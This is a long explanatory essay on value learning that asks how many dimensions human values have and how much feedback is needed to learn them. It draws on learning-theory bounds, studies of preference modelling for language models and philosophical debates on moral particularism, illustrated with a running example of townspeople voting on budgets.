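Cao's conclusion depends on the assumptions that each answer in the dataset is about a newly drawn target and that the learner must act on each target after only one answer about it. Under those assumptions, he is right. If all 1,024 targets are equally common, an assistant that has asked a million strangers one question each still knows little about what the next stranger wants after one answer from them.

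Value learning usually aims instead to collect many answers about the same person or the same shared values. If any noise is independent across answers, n answers about one target can carry up to n times as much information as one answer. The bound becomes 1 − (n + 1)/10, which falls to zero at nine answers. Ten answers are enough to identify the target with certainty if the person answers reliably and each question halves the remaining candidates, from 1,024 to 512 and eventually to one. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, like Cao, use Fano's inequality to derive a lower bound. All their demonstrations come from one set of weights, so the minimum error under their bound shrinks as demonstrations accumulate.

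More answers don't help when they add no new information, as with the votes between budgets with equal liberty scores. Asking Ana the same question ten times also adds little if she gives the same reply each time.

A bottleneck in values reduces the number of answers needed to identify a set of weights because it leaves fewer possible combinations, but a bottleneck in answers increases that number because each answer reveals less. If each weight can take one of ten levels, ten weights have 10¹⁰ possible combinations and a thousand weights have 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Identifying one combination takes at least 34 one-bit answers with ten weights and at least 3,322 with a thousand.

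### Someone has to supply the features

All these savings assume that the learner already has the right features. Abbeel and Ng's experiment on the grid of 64 blocks shows how much those features can reduce the number of demonstrations needed. Their learner came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations. A simpler method, which copied the expert's actions on each square the expert had visited and moved at random on the others, needed far more. Telling their learner which blocks mattered reduced the number it needed even further.

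Nobody has such a list for human values, and finding one also takes data. Abbeel and Ng pointed out that any reward function fits their form if every combination of situation and action gets its own feature, and they called constructing and selecting features automatically an important open problem. Syed and Schapire repeat the usual defence of assuming the features are known, which is that they are much easier to specify than the reward function. This is plausible for motorway driving, where the features are things like lanes, collisions and the distance to the next car, but less so for fairness, since people who all say they want fairness may disagree about how to score it.

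Syed and Schapire's theorem also shows how a flawed list of features weakens the guarantee. Suppose the best weighted sum of the listed features differs from the true reward by up to r, depending on the situation. Then ε′ can be at most (ε − 2r/(1 − γ))/3. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this limit reaches zero when r is 0.005, or half a percent of the largest possible reward in one step. If r is that large or larger, the guarantee doesn't hold for any number of demonstrations. With the looser tolerance of 10% of the maximum, the limit on r is 0.05.

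Someone who wants to imitate an expert and suspects that only ten of a thousand features matter, but isn't sure which ten, can keep all thousand and collect about 1.8 times as many demonstrations. If they guess ten and leave out one that matters, they may lose the guarantee.

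## What does it cost to discover the dimensions?

Guessing the features is risky, so a learner might try to discover them from people's answers instead. Suppose everyone shares a reward basis of k unknown directions. The learner then has to find both each person's weights and the k directions in the space of the d coordinates that describe each outcome.

Counting the unknown numbers gives a first idea of how hard it is to discover the dimensions. Suppose a language model represents each outcome with 4,096 coordinates, and k is 8. Each direction is a list of 4,096 numbers, so eight directions require 32,768 numbers, and each person adds only eight weights. Learning each person's values separately would require 4,096 numbers per person.

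| People | Unknowns, each person learned alone | Unknowns, shared directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 32,776 |
| 8 | 32,768 | 32,832 |
| 100 | 409,600 | 33,568 |
| 1,000 | 4,096,000 | 40,768 |

When people's weights share eight directions, knowing this starts to reduce the data needed at nine people. Any eight people's weights fit into some set of eight directions, so with eight people the assumption rules nothing out. *Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task* (Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues, 2023) proved a similar threshold for yes-or-no answers, where knowing that k or fewer people share k directions doesn't reduce the data needed.

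Du, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, worked out how the error shrinks as data accumulate. In their model, T people each rate n₁ outcomes, and each rating is the person's true reward plus random noise. The learner fits the shared directions and everyone's weights to these ratings. When a newcomer rates n₂ outcomes, the learner keeps the directions fixed and fits only the newcomer's weights. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the average squared error in the newcomer's predicted rewards is at most

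dk/(n₁T) + k/n₂

The first term is the error from estimating the directions, which contain dk numbers. All n₁T ratings help to estimate them. The second term is the error from estimating the newcomer's k weights, which only the newcomer's ratings can reduce. If a person's values are learned from that person's ratings alone, the error is d/n₂.

Suppose a thousand people each rate 5,000 outcomes and a newcomer rates 1,000. With d = 4,096 and k = 8, the two error terms are 0.0066 and 0.0080, measured in units of the noise variance. Without the shared directions, the newcomer would have to rate about 280,000 outcomes to get an error as low as their total.

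Under the theorem, a newcomer needs to rate only a few outcomes, but each of the original thousand people must rate well over d, about as many as it would take to learn that person's values separately. The outcomes they rate must also vary in every way that the newcomer's outcomes do. The guarantee is an average over newcomers whose weights favour no direction much more than the others. For a particular newcomer, the bound can be up to k times larger.

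### Who is in the sample

Pooling also requires the people in the sample to differ in enough ways. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, call this task diversity. A task here is one person's reward function. For a candidate set of directions, they compare the average error across the sampled people with the error for the newcomer it fits worst. The sample is diverse if the second error is at most 1/ν times the first, plus a small allowance. When rewards are weighted sums, ν depends on how evenly the sampled people's weights spread over the k directions. If everyone's weights are zero along some direction, ν is zero and there is no guarantee for newcomers.

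Suppose again that everyone in the town puts a weight of 0.1 on liberty and splits the remaining 0.9 between safety and equality. An analyst who learns directions from these residents needs only two to fit everybody perfectly. Every resident gives liberty one ninth of the combined weight on safety and equality, so any mixture of the two directions has the same ratio.

Now Ben moves in from elsewhere, with weights of 0.2 on safety, 0.7 on liberty and 0.1 on equality. The analyst can still match his votes on the three budgets exactly, but only by giving him weights of about −0.69 on safety, −0.11 on liberty and −0.29 on equality. According to this model, Ben votes for low taxes because he dislikes safety. If the council then proposes better street lighting, which improves safety and changes nothing else, the model predicts that he will oppose it, but he would support it. Requiring weights of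 zero or more wouldn't help, because the two directions then couldn't fit anyone who prefers low tax to patrols.

The analyst has learned liberty, but only as a fixed part of a bundle. Adding a million residents of the same kind would not let the analyst separate it from the rest.

A sample from one culture carries the same risk. If its members all trade liberty against other goods at about the same rate, their answers can't show that the rate could be different. Testing the model on other members of the culture won't reveal the problem, because the model can predict their answers well even if its directions don't suit outsiders.

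Adding a few outsiders makes the missing direction learnable in principle, but learning it may take a lot of data. Tripuraneni and colleagues prove an error bound for yes-or-no answers that follow a logistic model, in which the error from the directions is divided by ν. If the share of people in the sample who reveal some direction falls to a tenth of what it was, ν can also fall by a factor of ten. Everyone in the sample must then give a hundred times as many answers to keep that part of the bound unchanged. A researcher who can choose whom to ask would do better to recruit people with different values in roughly equal numbers.

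### From ratings to choices

Chatbot developers usually collect comparisons between responses rather than ratings. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies the scheme to comparisons. A pretrained model first turns each response into d coordinates. The learner then looks for the shared directions and personal weights that make everyone's recorded choices most likely under the Bradley-Terry model or a similar one. For a new person, it again keeps the directions fixed and fits only the weights.

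The algorithm then chooses a policy cautiously. It keeps every reward function that fits the data nearly as well as the best one, and picks the policy with the best worst-case reward across them. The bound on how much reward the newcomer loses has one part that shrinks with everyone's comparisons and another that shrinks only with the newcomer's. Both parts shrink with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving the bound takes four times as many.

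The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

- Each person's true reward is exactly a weighted sum of the same k functions of the pretrained coordinates.
- The sampled people's weights spread evenly over all k dimensions.
- Two sets of directions that predict nearly the same rewards are nearly the same set, apart from a rotation.
- There are enough comparisons for averages in the data to match those in the population. When the directions are linear, this takes on the order of d comparisons.

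In addition, the bound grows if the responses that people compared are a poor guide to those the new policy will produce.

The first assumption is the most demanding. It excludes anyone who cares about a ninth combination of the coordinates or about something the coordinates leave out. Park and colleagues also offer a cruder method that sorts people into clusters and learns one reward function for each. This needs less data per person, but the reward function fits people poorly if they differ much from the rest of their cluster.

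### When each person answers only a few questions

Few people will answer 4,096 questions. Whether a large crowd can make up for short questionnaires depends on what its members have in common.

*One for All* (Canal, Mason and colleagues, 2022) considers people who each have an ideal outcome and prefer whichever option is closer to it. Everyone measures closeness with the same metric, which specifies how much each feature counts and how features interact. With d features, the metric has D = d(d + 1)/2 free parameters, and each person's ideal has another d.

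With K people, that makes D + dK unknowns, so the average person must give at least d + D/K answers, even if every answer reveals the exact strength of a preference. Canal and colleagues constructed sets of questions that achieve this minimum. With ten features, D is 55, so one person must give 65 answers, 11 people must give 15 each, and 55 people must give 11 each. Adding people makes each person's share of the metric negligible, but everyone still has to give d answers to locate their own ideal. With 4,096 features, even a million people would have to give more than 4,100 answers each. People can give far fewer answers if the metric depends on only r combinations of the features. With enough people, the number each must give then grows with r instead of d.

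Canal and colleagues tested their method on the colour preferences of 48 people, who had compared every pair among 37 colours. They described each colour by its lightness and its position on a red–green and a blue–yellow scale. Learning a shared metric predicted choices better than weighting the three coordinates equally, and lightness dominated the metric. With fewer than about 20 comparisons per person, the shared metric did slightly better than a separate metric for each person. With more comparisons, separate metrics did better, which suggests that people's metrics were similar but not identical.

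Wang, So and Vinayak (2024) proved in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* that, in general, even a very large crowd cannot reveal the metric if nobody gives enough answers to locate their own ideal. If each person gives d answers or fewer and the options have no special structure, every possible metric fits the data, even with infinitely many people who report the exact strength of every preference.

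A case with two features shows why. Suppose the town has to decide how many millions to spend on parks and on libraries, and each resident has an ideal plan. A plan's squared distance from that ideal is a times the squared gap in parks spending plus b times the squared gap in library spending. The weights a and b measure how much missing the ideal by one million matters for parks and for libraries, and they are the same for everyone.

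Ana prefers spending one million on parks to spending nothing on them, and likewise for libraries. The strengths of these preferences, measured as differences in weighted squared distance, are 0.6 and 0.4. If the weights on parks and libraries, a and b, are both 1, her ideal is 0.8 million for parks and 0.7 million for libraries. If a is 3 and b is 0.5, it is 0.6 million and 0.9 million. Any other positive values of a and b also fit her answers, each with a different ideal. Each additional resident gives two more answers but also adds two unknowns, their own ideal amounts for parks and libraries, so the analyst learns nothing about a or b by asking more residents these questions.

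Now suppose that both of Ana's questions are about parks. The first compares one million with nothing, and the second compares two million with one million. If a is 1, the strengths are 0.6 and −1.4, where the minus sign means she prefers the smaller amount. If a is 3 and her ideal is 0.6 million, they are 0.6 and −5.4. The first strength minus the second is always 2a, wherever her ideal lies, so two answers from one resident are enough to calculate a.

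A second resident can reveal b by answering two similar questions about libraries. If having parks changes how much a shortfall in libraries matters, or vice versa, a third resident can reveal this by comparing plans that raise both equally. The six answers together determine the whole metric, although the analyst doesn't know any resident's full ideal.

Wang and colleagues proved that this works more generally. If the options fall into groups that each vary in only r dimensions, r + 1 answers per person can be enough, as long as the groups together cover the whole metric and enough people answer about each group. In their simulation with ten features, 80 one-dimensional groups and noisy yes-or-no answers, two comparisons per person were enough to recover the metric well. Recovery can fail when the options lie too far from their groups.

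If people share k directions, however, each person has only about k personal unknowns instead of d. Aliakbarpour and colleagues proved that k + 2 yes-or-no answers per person can be enough to find the directions, while k + 1 are not. With k + 1 answers, almost any candidate set of directions can fit each person perfectly, so the data provide no evidence against it. With one more answer, a bad candidate fails to fit some people, and the learner chooses the candidate that fails for the fewest.

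In the running example, each person would answer ten questions instead of several thousand. But the number of people sufficient under the bound grows exponentially with k. For eight directions and an error of 10%, it is around 10¹⁹ if the bound's unspecified constant is one. Far fewer may be enough in practice, since the bound gives a sufficient number rather than a necessary one. The result also assumes that a shared set of directions explains everyone's answers perfectly, and a newcomer would still have to answer many more than ten questions to reveal their own weights accurately.

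### Borrowing the directions

A learner could avoid much of this work if it could get the directions from another source, perhaps people's sense of which actions resemble each other. If two actions seem alike to most people, a moral judgment about one is probably a good guide to the other.

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested this idea with 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or refusing to pay a taxi driver. They asked 200 people how similar the actions were, covering all 1,225 pairs. Another 200 people each rated the actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten qualities, including morality, fairness, honesty and loyalty, with 20 people per quality.

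A simple program then tried to learn each set of average ratings. At each of 1,000 steps, it chose one of ten actions and received a noisy version of that action's rating. It predicted each action's rating from the ratings of similar actions, using similarity scores from one of 20 language models. It trained on 25 actions, then chose among the other 25 without further learning.

For most qualities, the program did better on the new actions when the language model's similarity scores were closer to people's. The correlation between closeness and average rating was 0.63 for morality, 0.35 for fairness and 0.23 for enjoyability. Difficulty was an exception, perhaps because what people find difficult depends on their own abilities.

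Wynn and colleagues also ran the program with people's own similarity judgments. On new actions, its choices had an average morality rating of 71, and about 18 in 1,000 were immoral, meaning people had rated them below 50. When the program instead judged similarity by the length of the descriptions, the average fell to 52 and immoral choices rose to 438 in 1,000. The advantage of using people's judgments was specific to human qualities. When the researchers rewarded the program for choosing long descriptions, similarity in length worked better during practice.

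These results show that human similarity judgments contain information about values, but they are expensive to collect. Wynn and colleagues collected 28,000 judgments for 50 actions. A thousand actions would have 499,500 pairs, and judging each pair 20 times would take about ten million judgments. The experiment also tested only how well the program learned the average opinion of English speakers in the United States, so it can't show that the borrowed similarities cover the ways people disagree.

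Language models provide similarity scores far more cheaply, but their scores match people's only loosely. The best of the 20 models had a correlation of 0.40 with human judgments. When Wynn and colleagues gradually blended human judgments into the models' scores, the program performed better with every model, so the mismatch had been lowering its performance.

Park and colleagues use a language model's 4,096 internal coordinates, but the learner must still find the eight directions among them. *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO* (Im and Li, 2024) studies how the variety of values affects this kind of learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on people's choices without fitting a separate reward model. The paper's main example uses a collection of personas, such as "risk-averse", each with 500 statements that fit it and 500 that don't. The model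 has to learn which statements to agree with.

In their analysis, training on one statement changes the model's answer to another in proportion to how much its internal descriptions of the two overlap. Training on a statement about cautious investing therefore improves the answer to a new statement about low-risk savings, but barely changes the answer to a statement with an unrelated description. If the descriptions overlap but the correct answers differ, training on one statement makes the answer to the other worse.

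The conditions for their guarantee depend on how many such concepts the data contain and how similar the responses are in structure. With more examples per concept, the model reaches a given accuracy in less training time. A later version, *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (Im and Li, 2025), concludes from the bound that a wide set of values is challenging to learn. If each concept needs a fixed number of examples, the total grows in proportion to the number of concepts. The number of concepts can be much larger than k, though, because a hundred personas might differ along only eight directions. Greater diversity makes the shared directions easier to discover, but it also gives the model more to learn.

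Borrowing dimensions works only if the source already captures the distinctions people care about. If a language model gives two outcomes the same coordinates, a learner that relies on those coordinates can't assign the outcomes different rewards, however much feedback it gets. Even if the coordinates are rich enough, the borrowed directions may come from people who all make some trade-off at the same rate. The learner will then misread newcomers who make it at a different rate, just as the analyst misread Ben.

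A newcomer's answers can reveal that a direction is missing, but only if they answer more questions than it takes to fit their weights. Ben's votes on the three budgets fit the town's two directions perfectly, so his vote for better street lighting would be the first sign of a missing direction.

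## Is there reason to expect that human values have few dimensions?

Sharing directions between people saves data only if there are few directions to share. Zarncke expects few because he thinks evolution imposed bottlenecks. In *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, he adds that these narrow channels let tiny genetic changes alter behaviour locally. He doesn't commit to particular channels, but he has in mind the "steering system" described by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. In Byrnes's model, ancient structures around the brainstem react innately to things like pain and sweetness. Their signals train the rest of the brain, which has to learn nearly everything else.

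The size of the genome limits how complex an innate reward system can be, but only loosely. The human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes, while a thousand weights with ten levels each take up about 415 bytes. The features being weighted take more information to specify, because genes can only build circuits that respond to something a young brain can detect, not to concepts like liberty or equality. Even so, Zarncke notes that Byrnes talks of thousands of lines of pseudocode (informal program code) in the steering system. If each drive took 50 lines, 5,000 lines would be enough for a hundred drives.

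Zarncke's point about small genetic changes may even favour a larger number of channels. A mutation can make people fonder of sweet food without changing how they treat their children only if the two behaviours have separate channels. If there were only ten channels, most mutations affecting one would change many behaviours at once.

### What experience adds

One commenter on the post accepts that the innate reward may be fairly simple but denies that this makes adult values simple. An AI with a simple training objective can learn complicated values from complicated data, and so can a brain. The commenter does think the complexity of values is limited, since they have to share the brain with everything else a person knows. Brains probably tend towards simple solutions, as any effective learning algorithm must, so a genetic bottleneck wouldn't be needed to explain a mild tendency towards simple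 values.

Imagine a child whose only innate reward is the approval of people nearby. She learns that fifty different things win approval, from sharing toys to supporting the local football team. If she wants these things only for the approval, a single quantity still drives all her choices, and she will drop each of them once the approval stops. If she comes to want them for their own sake, her values have fifty dimensions, each with its own weight, even though her genes supplied only one. Children with other upbringings will give the same fifty things different weights, or value other things altogether.

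Zarncke describes the channels as low-bandwidth, but that only limits how fast information arrives, and a child has years to receive it. One bit of approval or disapproval per waking hour adds up to about 117,000 bits in twenty years, which is 35 times as many as it takes to set a thousand weights with ten levels each.

Beren Millidge, who draws on neuroscience and machine learning, gives experience an even larger role. He thinks human values are mostly concepts people learn through language. A brain learns to predict what it will see and hear, and it forms concepts of fairness and loyalty because people constantly talk about them and judge each other by them. Another system attaches good or bad feelings to these concepts. Innate drives such as hunger dominate when basic needs go unmet, but they give little guidance once people are fed and safe. People then rely on what they have learned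 from their culture about how they should act. Millidge calls much of this speculative and expects many of the details to be wrong.

If Millidge is broadly right, the number of dimensions depends on which concepts a culture has and how it groups them. He argues that feelings spread between concepts that people often encounter together, which is why people who hold one opinion tend to hold others that have no logical connection to it. A town whose newspapers always praise low taxes alongside hunting and churchgoing might seem to have one dimension of disagreement where another town has three. The town's values really would have few dimensions, but this would reflect the newspapers more than human nature, and it could change when they did. However, Millidge expects AI systems that learn from human writing to form much the same value concepts, which makes it more promising to borrow directions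 from a language model.

### Must there be a pattern to learn?

People learn to use words like "wrong" from a finite number of cases and then apply them to new ones. Some philosophers think this shows that right and wrong must follow a pattern. Generalists hold that morality depends on principles, and particularists deny it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), Jonathan Dancy has done more than anyone to defend an especially radical form of particularism.

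Dancy's main argument starts from the claim that a reason in favour of an act in one situation can be a reason against it, or no reason at all, in another. For example, the fact that a remark is funny is usually a reason to make it, but may count for nothing if the remark is also offensive. A fixed weight on funniness can't represent this.

A reward function can use an extra feature to represent a value that depends on context. Suppose funniness is worth 2 among friends and −3 at a funeral. Giving "funny" a weight of 2 and "funny at a funeral" a weight of −5 produces both values. But the number of weights can grow quickly when features interact. Ten yes-or-no features need ten weights if each always counts the same way, 55 if every pair can interact, and 1,024 if every combination can have its own value.

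John McDowell, whose work inspired many particularists, raised a deeper doubt in 1981. Cruel acts, for example, may have nothing in common that one could describe without using moral concepts, even though no two acts can differ morally without differing in some descriptive way. Someone who doesn't share the moral outlook behind the concept might study a long list of cruel acts and still be unable to tell which other acts are cruel. Philosophers call this lack of a common descriptive feature the shapelessness of moral concepts.

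Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, first published in 2000. They point out that descriptive information guides moral judgment. We judge an act wrong when we hear that it broke a promise, change our minds when we learn that breaking the promise saved a life, and change them back when we learn that it also cost many more lives. They argue against shapelessness roughly as follows. A learner hears "right" and "wrong" applied to a finite number of acts, each with its descriptive features. If the right acts had no descriptive pattern in common, those examples would not help the learner judge the next act, just as the start of a random list does not help anyone predict the rest. But people do judge new cases, and they agree well enough to argue about them. So there must be a pattern, and learning the word means picking it up.

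(The promise example itself needs very little structure. If breaking a promise scores −1 and each life saved or lost counts for 10, the act scores −1, then 9, and then −21 once it turns out that three people died. The verdict flips twice, but every weight stays the same.)

Particularists answer that a learner may pick up a similarity that is visible only to someone who has come to share the moral outlook, much as people learn to hear that a joke is in bad taste. Dancy once described the virtuous person as having a "contentless ability" to see what matters. Tsu concludes in *Shapelessness and predication* that Jackson, Pettit and Smith have given no compelling reason to reject shapelessness. Generalists respond that people can also just hear that a sentence is ungrammatical, although grammar has rules.

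Value learning doesn't require generalists to be entirely right. A person's brain is finite and takes in descriptions of acts, or sights and sounds that could be described, so some finite rule leads from those descriptions to the person's verdicts. The rule might be as long as a full account of the brain. Generalists and particularists would both refuse to call it a moral principle, because it would be full of irrelevant detail and wouldn't explain why acts are wrong. But a machine that only has to predict what someone values could still use it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, the strongest defensible version of particularism is that moral thought doesn't depend on moral principles, even though some may exist.

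Shapelessness also has less argument behind it than its popularity suggests. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, finds no direct argument for it in the literature, and McDowell claimed only to be removing a prejudice against it. Väyrynen adds that words such as "pain" and "belief" may be just as shapeless when described in non-psychological terms, so the idea may have little to do with values in particular. He also stresses that shapelessness means there is no pattern at all, so even a pattern too complex for anyone to state or think would refute it.

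That last point is also a problem for Zarncke. Refuting shapelessness shows only that some pattern exists, but he needs the pattern to have few dimensions.

### Short rules and few dimensions

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, two generalists, come closer to what Zarncke needs. They accept that a reason for doing something in one context can be a reason against it in another. But they argue that a wise person could be reliable in new situations only if there were finitely many possible reasons and finitely many things that could strengthen, cancel or reverse them. Critics reply that people gain reliable knowledge in other fields without principles of this kind. Even if McKeever and Ridge are right, the number could be finite but large.

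Learning theory gives a rough idea of how large it could be. Suppose a learner considers only rules that it can write in b bits, and that one of these rules gives the correct verdict every time. If the learner picks any rule that fits m random cases, then with probability at least 1 − δ it will be wrong about at most a share ε of new cases, provided that

m ≥ (b · log 2 + log(1/δ))/ε

In this formula, the number of cases needed depends on b, the length of the rule, and not on the number of dimensions. At five bits a character, "count every household equally" takes about 150 bits. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, around 1,070 cases are enough to learn this rule, even though it sets a thousand weights in a town of a thousand households. Learning ten independent weights with ten levels each takes about 260 cases.

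Learning a thousand independent weights takes about 23,000 cases. A child who hears ten moral verdicts a day will hear that many in a little over six years. The formula makes the child's task look easier than it is, because it assumes that the verdicts contain no mistakes, that she already knows the features, and that she can search through all the possible rules. Still, it shows that a finite number of cases can be enough even when k is large. To be learnable, a pattern must have a short description in the learner's own terms, but that description can involve many dimensions.

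Some evidence suggests that people favour short rules. *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2008) modelled people as searching through a mental language of logical rules. The model fit well with how people had extended new categories in several well-known experiments, both on average and person by person. A rule such as "red, unless it is also large" is short in this language even though the two features interact. If people learn morality in the same way, each exception of the kind Dancy emphasises would be easy to learn, but many exceptions together would make a long rule.

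### Learning a moral rule from one example

People can sometimes learn a moral rule from very little evidence. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) examined how people decide whether a rule forbids only causing an outcome or also allowing it to happen. Participants who saw a single violation, in which someone intentionally caused the bad outcome, inferred that the rule forbade only causing it.

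Nichols and colleagues explain this by the size principle, under which the narrower of two hypotheses that fit the evidence is more probable. May (2023) illustrates it with dice in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*. A friend picks a die with between six and ten sides and rolls it twelve times, and every roll is below six. Any of the dice could produce these rolls, but a six-sided die is about 460 times as likely as a ten-sided one to produce that exact sequence.

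The same reasoning applies to a rule about litter. The narrow rule forbids only dropping litter, while the wide rule also forbids walking past someone else's. If the two violations are equally common, a scolding is twice as likely to be for dropping litter under the narrow rule as under the wide one. One scolding for dropping litter therefore raises the probability of the narrow rule from 50% to 67%, and five raise it to 97%, provided nobody is scolded for walking past.

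How people generalize from a single example may therefore depend on what they already expect. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that people expect a rule to forbid causing an outcome but not allowing it, because most of the rules they have met work that way. To test this, they taught some participants three rules that forbade both. Compared with people who had learned three ordinary rules, these participants were more likely to think that a fourth, unfamiliar rule also forbade both. Learning three rules that forbade both also had more effect than learning one.

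In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) applied the idea to whom a rule covers. They showed 480 adults and 120 children examples of people from one unfamiliar group breaking a new rule, and asked whether the rule also applied to a second unfamiliar group. The answers of adults and of seven- and eight-year-olds followed the statistical evidence, while five- and six-year-olds tended to apply the rule to everyone regardless of the evidence. Both adults and children chose the rule covering both groups more often than an unbiased statistical learner would have.

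In all these experiments, people choose between two readings of one rule, which takes only one bit of information. Partington and colleagues say that learners must consider a limited number of hypotheses for the inference to be manageable. Learners need less data because they know the candidates beforehand, as was true of the learners who started with the right features. Ayars and Nichols's results suggest that people get some of that knowledge from rules they learned earlier.

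The experiments also leave out conflicts between values, which the weights in a reward function are mainly there to settle. May points out that parents tell children not to lie, cheat or steal but rarely explain the exceptions, or what to do when another consideration overrides the rule. He thinks people learn these partly from good and bad experiences and partly by deliberating. Learning them this way could take far more than one example.

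Kleiman-Weiner et al. (2017) do model how people learn such weights. In their theory, a person's morality is a set of weights on abstract principles for taking other people's interests into account. A learner infers other people's weights from a few noisy observations. It assumes that these weights come from a common source, so it can use what it learns about one person to estimate another's weights. This is the closest of these proposals to Zarncke's picture, and it shows how a few weights could produce judgments about countless cases. But the principles are built into the model, so its success at learning weights isn't evidence of how many principles people have.

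Some evidence suggests that a single general strategy is easier to learn than many separate rules. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* reports experiments in which people faced 13 moral dilemmas and learned how their choices turned out. For some participants, weighing costs and benefits worked well, and for others, following rules did. The first group shifted towards its successful strategy more than the second did. The paper suggests that this is because there is only one cost–benefit strategy, whereas the relevant rule differed from dilemma to dilemma. Yet about half of the participants began by following the rule, so rules had remained common despite being harder to learn.

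### Deriving values from other values

Human values could also be simpler than they look if most of them follow from more basic ones, as de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. For example, he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom. He infers this because the cousin presumably values health and believes that scorpions threaten it.

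His formula for the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

Here r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. The impact of o on another outcome x is the expected value the person gets through x if o happens, minus the expected value they get through x if o doesn't happen. All the probabilities are the person's own beliefs.

Suppose nobody has ever asked Carla about a flood barrier. She gives losing her home a value of −150 and serious illness −50, and counts avoiding each as zero. She believes a flood would raise her chance of losing her home from zero to 60%, and her chance of illness from 10% to 30%. A flood is worth −150 × 0.6 − 50 × 0.2 = −100 to her. She also believes the barrier would cut the chance of a flood from 10% to 2%, which is worth 0.08 × 100 = 8. She finds the barrier ugly and gives that a value of −1, so its total value to her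 is 7 and she should vote for it.

To predict this one vote, an analyst had to know three things Carla cares about for their own sake, six of her beliefs, and which outcomes lead to which. A mistake in any of them could change the prediction. If Carla thinks the barrier won't hold back water, its value to her is −1 and she will vote against it, even though she dreads floods just as much. Inferring her values from her vote is harder still, because a strong dread of floods and modest confidence in the barrier would produce the same vote as a milder dread and more confidence.

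The calculation is a weighted sum. Carla's basic values are the weights, and the features are the changes she expects: a 4.8-point fall in her chance of losing her home, a 1.6-point fall in her chance of illness, and one ugly barrier. Unlike in the case of Ana and Ben, who agreed on how each budget scored and differed only in their weights, the scores here depend on what each person believes. A new proposal requires new beliefs, but no new weights if it matters only through outcomes that already have them. The analyst also has to decide how to treat false beliefs. Someone may want to smoke only because they wrongly think it is harmless, and de Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should help them get cigarettes.

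He does not say how many basic values there are. To support his claim that values have this structure, he cites neuroscience research suggesting that brains weigh options in a common currency of subjective value. That is evidence that people can compare very different goods, but a common currency doesn't limit how many goods there are, just as a supermarket can price ten thousand products in euros.

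The number of dimensions depends on how often people come to value for its own sake something they first wanted as a means. One way to tell whether someone still wants a thing only as a means is to change their belief about what it achieves. If an engineer persuades Carla that the barrier won't work and she loses interest in it, she wanted it only as protection. But a man who learned as a boy to keep promises because it made people trust him may still feel bound by a promise to someone who has died, even if nobody else knows about it. Keeping promises then needs its own weight, which an analyst who knew only what he wanted as a boy would have left out.

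## Do recorded human preferences show few dimensions?

Arguments about evolution and learning leave the number of dimensions open, but people's recorded choices might settle it. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* proposes asking people to choose between pairs of options that involve their values, training a learner on more and more of the answers, and plotting how well it predicts new ones. If values have k dimensions, Zarncke expects the curve to flatten after somewhere between k log k and k² comparisons. These formulas give 23 and 100 for ten dimensions, and about 6,900 and a million for a thousand. They leave out constant factors, so they are compatible with his estimate that the bend, or elbow, for ten dimensions comes at around 150 comparisons.

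If a learner's predictions improved much more slowly after 150 yes-or-no answers, that would be some evidence against preferences depending on a thousand independent and equally important weights. If each weight can take ten levels, identifying them all takes at least 3,322 answers, so the predictions should still be improving long after the 150th.

But the curve can flatten for other reasons. If the town only votes on budgets with equal liberty scores, predictions stop improving once the learner knows the weights on safety and equality. Inconsistent answers also limit accuracy. Ana picks patrols over low tax only 57% of the time, so nobody can predict that vote with more than 57% accuracy, however well they know her values. Finally, a learner picks up the heavily weighted features first. Hundreds of others may each add so little accuracy that the curve looks flat, even if one of them, such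 as clean water, rarely varies but matters a great deal when it does.

A missing elbow would be just as hard to interpret, because even when k is only ten, a learner may need thousands of answers to find the right directions among thousands of coordinates. A better test would vary the questions widely, repeat some of them to measure consistency, and compare learners that use different numbers of dimensions. Researchers who build personalised chatbots have made that last comparison.

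### Fitting shared directions to choices

In *LoRe*, the outcomes are chatbot responses, each described by 4,096 coordinates from an existing reward model. Each user's weights on the shared directions are zero or positive and add up to one.

Suppose two directions happen to measure detail and warmth. One reply scores 2 on detail and 0 on warmth, and another scores 0 on detail and 1 on warmth. For a user who weights detail at 0.7 and warmth at 0.3, the replies have rewards of 1.4 and 0.3, so the Bradley-Terry model gives her a 75% chance of picking the detailed one. If she picks it, the penalty is −log 0.75, or 0.29. If she picks the warm one, the penalty is −log 0.25, or 1.39. The learner averages the penalties for each user, adds up the averages, and keeps adjusting both the directions and everyone's weights to reduce the total. Nobody specifies in advance what the directions should mean.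 To choose how many to use, the researchers tried numbers from 2 to 50 and kept the one that best predicted choices they had set aside.

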